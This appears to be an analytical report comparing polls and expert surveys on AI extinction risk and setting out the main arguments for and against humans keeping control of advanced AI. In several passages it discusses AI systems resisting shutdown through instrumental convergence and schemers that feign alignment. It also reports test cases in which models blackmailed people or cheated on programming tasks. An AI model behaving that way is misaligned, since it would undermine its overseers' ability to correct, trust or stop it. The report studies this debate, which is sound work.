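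The answers to that question are a reason not to treat survey responses as worked-out forecasts. Only 28.4% of respondents expected AI that could do every job, while more expected uncontrollable superintelligence. Some may have thought that a superintelligence would still be unable to do certain manual jobs, such as plumbing. Others had probably never considered the two questions together.

The study has the usual weakness of a low response rate, at 25%. The choice of three classes is also debatable, since BIC favoured three and a related measure favoured four. But three classes fitted the data acceptably, and local independence held much better than in the American study.

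### How many Americans fear extinction

Several American polls in 2026 asked directly about the end of humanity. Their results look inconsistent until one sees what each of them counted.

The market research firm Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico added these together and wrote, as quoted by Common Dreams, that 63% say AI "could destroy humanity one day". That total combines people who think humanity is almost certain to be destroyed with people who may think it will probably be fine.

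*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports a higher figure from later that month because the poll asked about concern, and people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a much lower figure from a poll by the magazine The Argument, which asked whether extinction was likely.

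| Poll | Sample and dates (2026) | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 1,202 adults, 24–27 September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, in The Blaze | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| The same poll | The same sample | A significant risk or near-certainty | 37% |
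| The Argument, in Jain | 3,008 registered voters, 29 May–3 June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico, in The Blaze | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |

Moving the cut-off within the Politico poll changes the result from 17% to 63%, so wording could account for most of the spread even if opinions did not differ. Timing may explain some of the rest. The September polls followed many news reports about current and former Anthropic employees who had warned that AI could kill everyone, and about company heads who wanted to slow down. The Argument's poll came before those reports, and it also sampled registered voters instead of all adults.

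Only the answer "almost certainly" clearly shows that a respondent expects catastrophe, and even that answer does not make someone a pessimist about control, because they might expect humans to cause the catastrophe with AI that follows instructions. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 people on 16–18 September, similarly found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that even more worried about people misusing them. Worrying about AI acting on its own is close to fearing a loss of control, but an agent that does harm on its own could still be easy to switch off afterwards.

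Fear of extinction also has little effect on what voters care about most. Only 6% of voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. Jain treats this as a puzzle. Perhaps these voters think nothing can be done, or perhaps "likely" is an easy answer to give about something they seldom think about, but the poll can't show which explanation is right.

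Public First asked the Politico questions in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the United States, with more than 2,000 respondents in each country. According to the Ukrainian news site IRTAFAX, between 55% and 65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk. Between 22% and 33% thought the risk very low or non-existent. On average, 12% across the six countries thought destruction was nearly certain, compared with 17% in the United States. Answers varied little between countries, but all six are wealthy and Western, so the findings may not hold in Asia or Africa.

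### Whether to stop, slow down or carry on

Support for halting AI development depends heavily on the alternatives a pollster offers. The Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's campaigning organisation, commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025. In its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), just under two-thirds backed a pause until developers had proved their systems safe. A year later, 48% in the Politico poll wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. Quinnipiac also offered the option of slowing down, which 47% of respondents chose, while only 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems.

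The three polls offered different choices, so their results do not show that support for a pause collapsed. The Future of Life Institute's wording made safety the condition for continuing. In Politico's wording, as Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* reports it in Turkish, people who favoured a pause also had to accept that AI was already good enough, while the other option mentioned important benefits. Neither option suited people who wanted better medical AI but feared the risks, and 22% said they did not know. Quinnipiac included a middle option, which attracted people who would otherwise have had to choose between stopping and continuing. All three results are compatible with most people wanting more caution but disagreeing about how much.

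Party made some difference. In the Politico poll, 58% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 wanted a pause, compared with 44% of Donald Trump's voters. Nearly half of Trump's voters thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. That answer is better evidence of their views on rivals than of their views on control, since someone who doubts that AI can be controlled may think losing to China would be worse.

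Two polls found that nearly two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% for February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 64% in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC on 24–28 September. Opinion could still have shifted in either direction between the polls, because Pew's results include 16% who were not sure, while almost everyone in the later poll chose one of its three answers.

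*Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) breaks down the later poll by party and age. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too fast" (76% against 54%), and people under 30 were more likely to say so than people aged 60 or over (70% against 60%). The age difference fits poorly with the idea that people worry about AI because they are unfamiliar with new technology.

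### Liking AI, using it and holding a settled view

Poll results differ much more on whether Americans like AI. In an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters in February and March 2026, 26% viewed AI favourably and 46% negatively (The Washington Times, 2026). In a HarrisX survey of 2,011 registered voters in July, 56% viewed it favourably and 36% unfavourably, according to *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026).

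People who took neither side explain only a small part of the gap. They made up 28% of the NBC survey and 8% of the HarrisX survey, but among those who did take a side, 36% were favourable in the first and 61% in the second, which is still a gap of 25 points. A change in opinion between March and July is also an unlikely explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the share expecting AI to have a positive impact on the country over ten years only went from 17% to 18% over roughly the same months. The likelier causes are the exact wording, the questions that came before it, and how each firm found its respondents. A commentator could cite a professional poll to argue that Americans love AI or that they hate it.

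Annenberg's survey is unusually informative because most respondents answered it twice. Of the 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July 2026, 1,241 had also answered in February and March. In the summer, 39% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, 18% a positive one and 35% an equal mixture. These totals had hardly changed since the earlier round, but individual answers had. The correlation between a person's two answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their relative position. Some people became more pessimistic, others became more optimistic, and some no doubt just ticked a neighbouring box. Many respondents do not seem to have a stance as this report defines it, which is a settled position.

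People's expectations also vary by subject. Annenberg found that 57% expected AI to be good for medical research and 16% expected it to be bad, but only 6% expected it to be good for personal privacy and 69% expected it to be bad. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. Asking these people whether they are optimists or pessimists would make them choose between two views that they can reasonably hold together.

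How often people use AI is a weak guide to their attitudes toward it, which counts against sorting them by use, as Axios does. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 50% of Americans overall. Annenberg did find that heavy users were less pessimistic than non-users about AI's effect on the country, but even they were evenly split, with 29% expecting a positive impact and 29% a negative one. Among non-users, 9% expected a positive impact and 54% a negative one.

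### What Americans have not been asked about control

American pollsters do ask about control of AI, but mostly about whether people want it. About eight in ten adults told the Associated Press and NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that large majorities of every party said developers should build the most powerful systems only if people could shut them down and keep them under control.

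Pessimists and pragmatists would agree with both statements. Most optimists would too, adding that control will not be difficult. Doubters might be indifferent, but few would say that AI ought to escape human control. The answers can therefore help a politician decide whether to support safety rules, but they are almost useless for finding out who thinks control is possible.

Support for regulation also doesn't show which view someone holds. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 68% told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI. A pragmatist supports such rules because she thinks they will work, but a pessimist may support them as better than nothing, and a doubter may support them to stop today's chatbots from giving bad medical advice.

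Of these public surveys, only the Swedish one asked people to predict whether AI would become uncontrollable, and a "no" could mean either that the respondent expects people to control highly advanced AI or that they don't expect such AI at all. A better survey would first ask whether respondents expect AI that far exceeds human ability, and by when. It would then ask those who do whether people will be able to correct and stop it, and whether that depends on new laws or safeguards. These three questions would roughly separate the four stances.

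### Experts: controllable tool or uncontrollable agent?

Field, whose question about turning off misbehaving AIs was discussed earlier, ran the most detailed survey of what experts think about control. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on the most common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers. Several concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Seven of the nine statements are relevant to the dispute about control.

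| Statement (shortened) | All: agree | Safety researchers: average | Academics: average | Industry: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
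| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups came closest on whether AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves (goals), where their averages were within 0.4 of one another. They were much further apart on whether AGI is near (capability) and whether people can always turn a bad system off (recovery). If these averages are representative, whether AI will "want" to survive is probably not the main source of disagreement between safety researchers and their colleagues. Many academics accept that such drives will emerge, but they expect them later or expect the off-switch to work anyway.

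Field divides the experts into two worldviews. Those who see AI as a "controllable tool" think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that anyone can turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. They also tend to want AGI sooner. Those who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect self-preservation to emerge and think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. In this report's terms, the "uncontrollable agent" view is close to pessimism, while the "controllable tool" view includes both optimists and doubters.

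The evidence for two distinct camps is weaker than their names suggest. Field found that beliefs within each world view tended to be correlated, but this would also happen if experts were spread along a continuum between the two views, with most near the middle. Since 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both. These respondents hold one belief from each camp, which is consistent with thinking that the danger is exaggerated but worth working on.

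Latent class analysis is one way to test for separate groups, but 111 people are too few for it. With nine five-point statements, even a two-class model has 73 quantities to estimate.

The sample is especially small for safety researchers, the group that shows the sharpest contrast. Most of them came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. All their averages in the table are multiples of one-seventh, allowing for rounding, which suggests that only seven people answered. If so, none of the seven agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, because a single "agree" would have pushed the average above 1.29. Seven people from similar backgrounds are poor evidence about safety researchers in general, though the gap is so wide that a larger sample would probably still show one.

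### Does knowing more make experts worry more?

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the argument about avoiding shutdown. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of the term. Another was scalable oversight, which means ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of the respondents familiar with it, 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

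Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. But safety researchers know AI safety vocabulary and reject the statement about the off-switch, so they account for some of the difference. If all seven were in the familiar group, excluding them would raise the share of that group who agreed from 15% to a little over 20%. That is still well below 41%, but it would represent only three or four people.

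The link may also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

In an experiment within the survey, Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts, then asked for the ratings again. Three of the texts were warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention catastrophe. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to distinguish from chance, and the warnings had no clearly greater effect than the news article. This makes it less likely that one good explanation would bring sceptics to agree, but it doesn't refute the idea that knowledge changes minds, since participants read for only a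 few minutes and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

Among the Swedish public, people who rated their own knowledge of AI as good had 2.8 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, though they were not clearly more likely to be optimists than ambivalents. This is compatible with Field's result, because Field tested familiarity with the arguments for danger, while the Swedes rated their knowledge of AI in general.

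Field published the results in February 2025, so they predate all the evidence from 2026. That evidence bears most on the ratings about capability. In the survey, 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it. Experts could have changed their minds about either since then without changing their views on the off-switch.

A larger survey shows that experts are sensitive to wording too. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Fors Connolly and colleagues report that these researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. The researchers put the same odds on every occupation being fully automated by 2116, although the two outcomes sound nearly the same.

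## What pessimists and optimists claim about control

Field's survey shows that experts disagree about whether people can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly, but its five-point ratings leave out their reasons. The people who lead the public argument do give reasons, and most of them argue in steps, so a critic can reject some steps and check whether the conclusion still follows.

### Impossible, unlikely or too risky

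People who warn about losing control of AI draw three different conclusions. Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, think control is very unlikely on the present course. In *The Problem*, an essay both men reviewed, MIRI's staff say they expect that safe designs exist in principle but see no realistic hope of one soon.

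Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, mostly argue that the risk is too great to take. Common Dreams reports that Hinton puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%, which implies that he expects humanity to survive. He said in late 2026 that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. Bengio told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable.

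Different evidence would count against each conclusion. A reliable method of controlling superintelligence would refute Yampolskiy. It would refute Yudkowsky and Soares only if it also arrived in time and developers used it. Bengio could maintain his position despite almost any encouraging evidence, because it depends on how much risk a person is willing to accept.

### The case that everyone dies

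Yudkowsky and Soares made their case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The steps below follow MIRI's essay and AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025).

1. To finish long, difficult tasks in a surprising world, an AI system must keep steering towards a result whatever gets in its way. In that sense, a superintelligence will have goals.
2. Training rewards behaviour. It does not install the goals developers have in mind, and the goals it does produce will probably be different.
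3. A system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it stays switched on, keeps that goal and gains resources.
4. A superintelligence with unintended goals would therefore come into conflict with people, and it would win.
5. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to win. If the methods fail on a system that is strong enough, nobody gets a second try.
6. Nobody understands AI well enough to succeed on the first try.

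They conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

A system can have a "goal" in the sense used here without having any feelings about it. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them but never stops playing to win.

The third premise is instrumental convergence, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro put in its classic form in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). Suppose an AI system's only goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person who tries to switch it off is an obstacle to that goal, so the system has a reason to resist even if it has no fear of death. It also has a reason to resist being given a new goal, because the ball would then be less likely to reach the top. More energy and more computers would improve its chances of success, so it has a reason to acquire those too.

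The instrumental convergence argument identifies actions that would help a system achieve its goal, but it doesn't establish what training will make a system want or that the system will take those actions. A system that also puts heavy weight on obeying people, or whose goal is small and soon finished, has little to gain from seizing a power station. Steven Byrnes, a pessimistic researcher, includes this condition in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), where he expects a capable AI system to escape control if it wants something in the world more strongly than it wants to obey.

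### Do developers get what they train for?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that training an AI towards a goal doesn't reliably make it pursue that goal, and their main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but it produced people who like sweetness. Sweetness and energy went together until people could invent sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference between what people pursued and what helped them survive became a big one once technology improved. Likewise, an AI trained to win human approval might find, once it had enough power, that it could get people to express more approval by drugging them than by helping them.

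In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call evolution a poor analogy for AI training. They run Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate work, so they have a stake in the debate. They point out that evolution can only select genes, which contain nothing a person learns during life, whereas AI training adjusts every weight that determines the system's behaviour. They think upbringing is a better comparison. A child raised where everybody considers lending at interest immoral will very likely come to think so too.

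Their distinction is real, and it weakens the analogy. But it doesn't show that developers get what they train for. The agent that ignored the coin and ran to the coin's old location was also trained by directly adjusting its weights, so training can produce unintended goals even when it acts on the whole network. Optimists and pessimists still disagree about how far those goals will stray from the intended ones, and whether developers will find out while they can still correct them.

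MIRI's second argument for expecting bad goals is that most possible goals would be bad for people. It compares these goals to lottery tickets, most of which lose. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form of the argument: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked the related argument that training will probably produce schemers, systems that pretend to be aligned while pursuing other goals, because so many different goals would make a system scheme. They applied the same reasoning to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible sums. The rules that get those 992 sums right but most others wrong vastly outnumber the rules that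 work in general. By that reasoning, the network should have failed on new sums, but it learned to add.

Other researchers showed that bad networks are possible by deliberately rewarding networks for failing on unseen examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on the rest. Ordinary training avoids such networks, so we can infer little about how likely they are from how many are possible.

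This is a good reply to anyone who relies on counting alone. But researchers can check whether a network has learned to add by giving it new sums, whereas a system that behaved well only because someone was checking would pass new tests too. The adding network's success also doesn't show which goals a system will pursue once it has powers it never had in training.

Belrose and Pope go further and doubt that an AI system has a "true goal" behind its behaviour. They imagine hospital software that asks a language model for many surgical plans and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They expect a more powerful search to find useless plans that exploit flaws in the rating program, such as cleaning the operating theatre for ever and never operating, rather than devious ways to avoid lawsuits, such as blackmailing the management. MIRI would answer that such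 software could never run a hospital for a year, and that a system able to do so would have to be much more coherent. If so, the two sides should expect different behaviour on long and difficult projects.

### Does gradual progress give people more tries?

Yudkowsky defends the claim that the first failure is final in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). One of his examples is Viking 1, which landed on Mars in 1976. NASA's engineers knew they could never visit it for repairs, so they enabled it to receive new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another message, so the engineers could not correct the error.

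Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between AI that is too weak to resist and AI that can kill everyone. They compare AI systems between these extremes to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. They argue that AI systems will spend time at this intermediate stage, and that people will notice and fix problems. OpenAI made its models much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 in this way, without any grand solution to alignment.

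Yudkowsky answered with a dragon analogy in a debate beneath *The Problem*. However slowly a dragon grows, its owner has handled it only while it was too small to burn down the city, and what the owner learned then has to work on the adult the first time. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected that a difference between the test and the real situation matters only if it affects whether the method works. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. He accepted that one difference could be crucial: a system plotting against people would have a reason to behave until it was strong enough to win.

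Yudkowsky then supposed that 24 things change between the safe stage and the dangerous one. Early systems reveal 12 of them and clever researchers foresee another six, which leaves six surprises. He made up these numbers as an illustration, and no one has the data to replace them. In the same debate, one participant estimated that three years of roughly human-level AI before superintelligence would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

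Having only one try makes failure worse, but it does not make failure probable. Yudkowsky also cites the Maginot Line, the fortifications that failed to protect France in 1940, but a commenter on *Irretrievability* pointed out that Germany had only one try too, and succeeded. To show that failure is probable, Yudkowsky also needs the premise that people understand AI too poorly to prepare well. He claims that we will not learn enough from weaker systems, but denies ever having said that we can learn nothing from them.

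Some optimists hope that AI will do the necessary alignment research. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* imagines 10,000 copies of the best and most trustworthy researchers working at ten times human speed. In months, they could do far more alignment research than people have done. Developers would have to align only systems about as clever as themselves, and those systems would help align the next generation. MIRI considers it unsound to give this work to AI that nobody has aligned. The plan therefore depends on whether developers could tell that the first generation was trustworthy.

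### Yampolskiy and the perpetual safety machine

In *Why They Disagree* (2026), the management scholars Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Yampolskiy's 2024 argument runs as follows.

1. A perpetual motion machine is physically impossible.
2. Controlling superintelligence permanently would be like building a perpetual safety machine.
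3. AI systems will go on learning, start modifying themselves and meet malicious people.
4. Controlling them permanently would be like writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. Nobody has ever done this.
5. Mathematical proof can't give complete certainty about a program, especially one that rewrites itself and can store parts of its code elsewhere.
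6. With a risk to humanity's existence, there is no second chance.

Yampolskiy concludes that the control problem is unsolvable in the long run, because nobody can guarantee permanent safety.

The comparison with perpetual motion makes this argument sound stronger than it is. Perpetual motion would break the law of conservation of energy, but no known law of nature prevents people from controlling something more intelligent than themselves. Without the analogy, the other premises support only the conclusion that certainty is unattainable. The software comparison also assumes that any bug could be fatal, but most bugs in ordinary software are not.

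A little arithmetic shows how much room there is between "no guarantee" and "no chance". If the risk of losing control is the same every year, failure becomes nearly certain in the end. At 1% a year, the chance of keeping control for a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. But suppose the risk starts at 1% and halves every year as safeguards improve. The chance of keeping control for ever is then

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.005) × (1 − 0.0025) × … ≈ 0.98

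Neither case offers a guarantee, but the prospects are very different. To show that control will fail, Yampolskiy would have to show that the risk can't fall fast enough. He gives a reason to think it might not, since the systems would keep changing, but that is a forecast about whether safeguards will keep up with the dangers.

Yampolskiy could also say that a 2% chance of losing everything is too high. Many people would agree, but this is Bengio's kind of argument, and it would apply even if control were possible.

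### LeCun: slow progress and good defences

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and disagrees with both about the danger. Koçak and colleagues analysed an interview he gave to the same podcast in 2024. The main steps of his argument follow, along with his well-known point about human drives.

1. AI will improve gradually, so developers can correct each version before they build the next.
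2. People have always found countermeasures to new technologies.
3. Breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so nobody keeps a decisive lead.
4. Everyone will have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and it will block attacks as a spam filter does.
5. The urge to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals, not from intelligence. Engineers can leave it out and build in limits.

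LeCun concludes that catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. His doubts about language models are a separate argument.

The point about drives does not rebut instrumental convergence, which requires only a goal and enough ability, not an urge to dominate. LeCun responds with a different design, in which the system plans its actions to satisfy objectives and limits that engineers write. This would partly avoid the worry that training instils the wrong goals, but engineers would still have to write objectives that stay safe when a very capable planner pursues them. Nobody has yet built a highly capable system of this kind to test.

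The spam filter comparison also has a weakness, because an assistant as clever as the attacker protects its owner only if it is loyal. A flaw in how developers align AI could therefore affect attackers and defenders alike. Yudkowsky adds that superintelligences might do better by making a deal with one another than by protecting people. If breakthroughs spread quickly, no single company would gain supremacy, but more people would have dangerous abilities.

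Countermeasures have a good record against dangers that people survived. Yampolskiy thinks computer security is a misleading precedent because a company can recover from a hack. LeCun expects early failures to be small and instructive. According to Koçak and colleagues, the two men agree on the current state of the technology and agree that extinction is unacceptable. They disagree about how quickly new abilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. Observation can help answer both questions.

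### Belrose and Pope: easier to control than people

Belrose and Pope gave the most direct optimistic argument in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", which Byrnes quotes at length.

1. Developers can read and change every connection in an AI system. Parents and teachers can influence a child's brain only from outside, through example, reward and punishment.
2. Even these crude methods work fairly well, since most people grow up reasonably decent.
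3. If a system were secretly plotting murder, training would tend to take the plot apart, because the same circuits could do something that improves performance.
4. Developers control everything a system perceives. They can also erase its memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like.

They conclude that AI should be easier to control than people, and put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

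Byrnes replies that being able to read the weights doesn't mean developers understand them. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares similarly says that access to the weights is a reason for hope, but that slow progress in research into what they mean undermines it. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a training algorithm can change a model's behaviour without anyone understanding the weights. But it changes behaviour in the situations that developers use in training, and the pessimists are worried about behaviour in other situations.

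Byrnes also doubts the comparison with children. He thinks children become decent largely because of innate drives, which no one yet knows how to write down. He expects powerful AI to learn continually, as brains do, which would make repeated experiments less useful because each one would change the system. He also says a person can keep learning for years without losing a secret desire. Belrose replied in the comments on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* that the argument requires only that developers align the system by working directly on its insides, not that future AI resemble language models.

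Byrnes's strongest objection applies even if Belrose and Pope are right that control is technically easy. Somebody might still build an AI system that relentlessly pursued money, victory in a war or scientific fame, and others might think it wrong to create minds that only obey. Belrose and Pope's essay mostly concerns whether developers can control AI. For the risk of extinction to be as low as 1%, nearly everyone who builds powerful AI must also choose to control it, or others must be able to contain the systems that are left uncontrolled.

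### Andreessen: a tool that makes everything better

Marc Andreessen's optimism is mainly about what AI is for. In two 2023 essays, "Why AI Will Save the World" and "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", he argued roughly as follows.

1. Intelligence is behind almost everything that has improved human life.
2. AI will give people much more of it.
3. AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. It is not alive, so it will not develop motives and decide to kill us.
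4. Delaying AI costs the lives that it would have saved.

Andreessen concludes that people should develop AI as fast as they can.

The benefits may well be enormous, and a pessimist can agree that delay has drawbacks. But Andreessen's inference from "not alive" to "no motives" is weak. Stockfish, a chess program, is code that people own, yet it works against its opponent's plans. Stockfish can only play chess, as Andreessen could reply, but companies now sell AI agents for their ability to act elsewhere.

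In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) objects to the assumption that controllable AI would be safe, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do terrible damage on the orders of a dictator or a doomsday cult. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) says that many people find rogue AI implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no risk to humanity's existence. An optimist about control therefore needs a further argument to be an optimist about the outcome, although this doesn't show that AI will escape control.

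### What each side should expect to see first

Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares make no testable predictions about systems weaker than superintelligence. When a chatbot behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers trained it to sound friendly, so its behaviour reveals little about its goals. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everybody. They say the suspicion is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

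Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence in the book's online appendix, including cases in which models blackmailed people in tests and cheated on programming tasks. They say one would expect this behavior if AI had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and cheating are very human. That is a fair objection to the claim about alien drives, but it should not reassure anyone about control, since people also lie to their supervisors and resist being removed.

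Nielsen explains why a detailed case for the danger is hard to make. If a person can describe a route to extinction, finding that route doesn't take superhuman intelligence. Responsible people are reluctant to publish such routes, and a convincing warning may lead others to prevent what it predicts. These are good reasons for not describing the final catastrophe in detail, but they don't justify making no predictions about the next few generations of AI.

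Few of these writers have said exactly what would change their minds, so most of the entries below are inferences from their premises.

| Case | What we should see before superintelligence | What would embarrass it |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Agents that resist correction more as their tasks get longer; fixes that stop working when systems gain new abilities | Several generations of capable agents that had real chances to evade control and did not, with no hidden aims on inspection |
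| Yampolskiy | Every safeguard failing eventually as systems improve | A safeguard that demonstrably holds while a system rewrites itself |
| Hinton and Bengio | Some serious warning signs, with safety research behind capability | Strong evidence that the risk is below the level they would accept |
| LeCun | Small, repairable failures; several developers close together; defences that keep up with attacks | One developer pulling far ahead, or agents resisting correction when nobody gave them a drive to do so |
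| Belrose and Pope | Better control as training improves, including in situations that developers did not train for | A system that keeps a secret goal through training meant to remove it |
| Andreessen | Great benefits, and harm only where people direct it | Agents that knowingly defy their owners to achieve a goal |

Good evidence can fit both optimists' and pessimists' claims. The computer scientist Boaz Barak judges in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes. Belrose and Pope would expect this improvement. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept it too, because they think the decisive problems appear later, but each further generation of models that improves without a nasty surprise should make them less confident.

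### Who has changed their mind?

In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. His warning came days after a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. Common Dreams reports that Wang also questioned whether superintelligence was inevitable and said the industry had to leave its "default path". He still believed a good future was possible. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noted that Wang had not said Meta would slow down.

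Wang's warning is striking because of his job, but it was a smaller change of view than it appears. "Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper he co-wrote, had already discussed losing control of AI that improves itself. His position in November was close to a pragmatist's, since he thought the outcome depended on what companies did next.

Others have changed their estimates more clearly, and in both directions. The economist Noah Smith told Shapira, who hosts the programme *Doom Debates*, that he had become much more worried. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, became less worried that the first stage of training would create a coherent misaligned system. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he put the chance of this at 1 to 5%, down from 5 to 10%. He and his co-authors had argued in early 2023 that this stage would produce a predictor of text rather than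 an agent, and this has so far held for much larger models. He still considers the wider alignment problem unsolved.

### What a p(doom) figure can tell us

People often sum up their view in a number called p(doom), their probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. These figures are hard to compare. MIRI's essay gives two from Hinton and one from Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on aligning superintelligence until 2024. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* also gives two, one from the author's own reasoning and one after he adjusts it.

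| Who | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leaders | Over 90% | Extinction, unless governments act aggressively and soon |
| Hinton, April 2024 | Over 50% | The "existential threat", with no date |
| Hinton, on another occasion | 10% | AI wiping out humanity within 20 years |
| Leike, August 2023 | 10–90% | An extinction-level catastrophe from superintelligence |
| *My P(doom) is 17.42%* | 42% and 17% | Doom, before and after the adjustment |
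| Belrose and Pope, 2023 | 1% | Human extinction because of AI |

Some of these people are answering different questions. MIRI's figure applies if governments fail to act, while Hinton's 10% covers only a limited period. People also use "doom" to mean different things. A commenter on *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* counts a permanent dystopia as doom, even if many people survive it.

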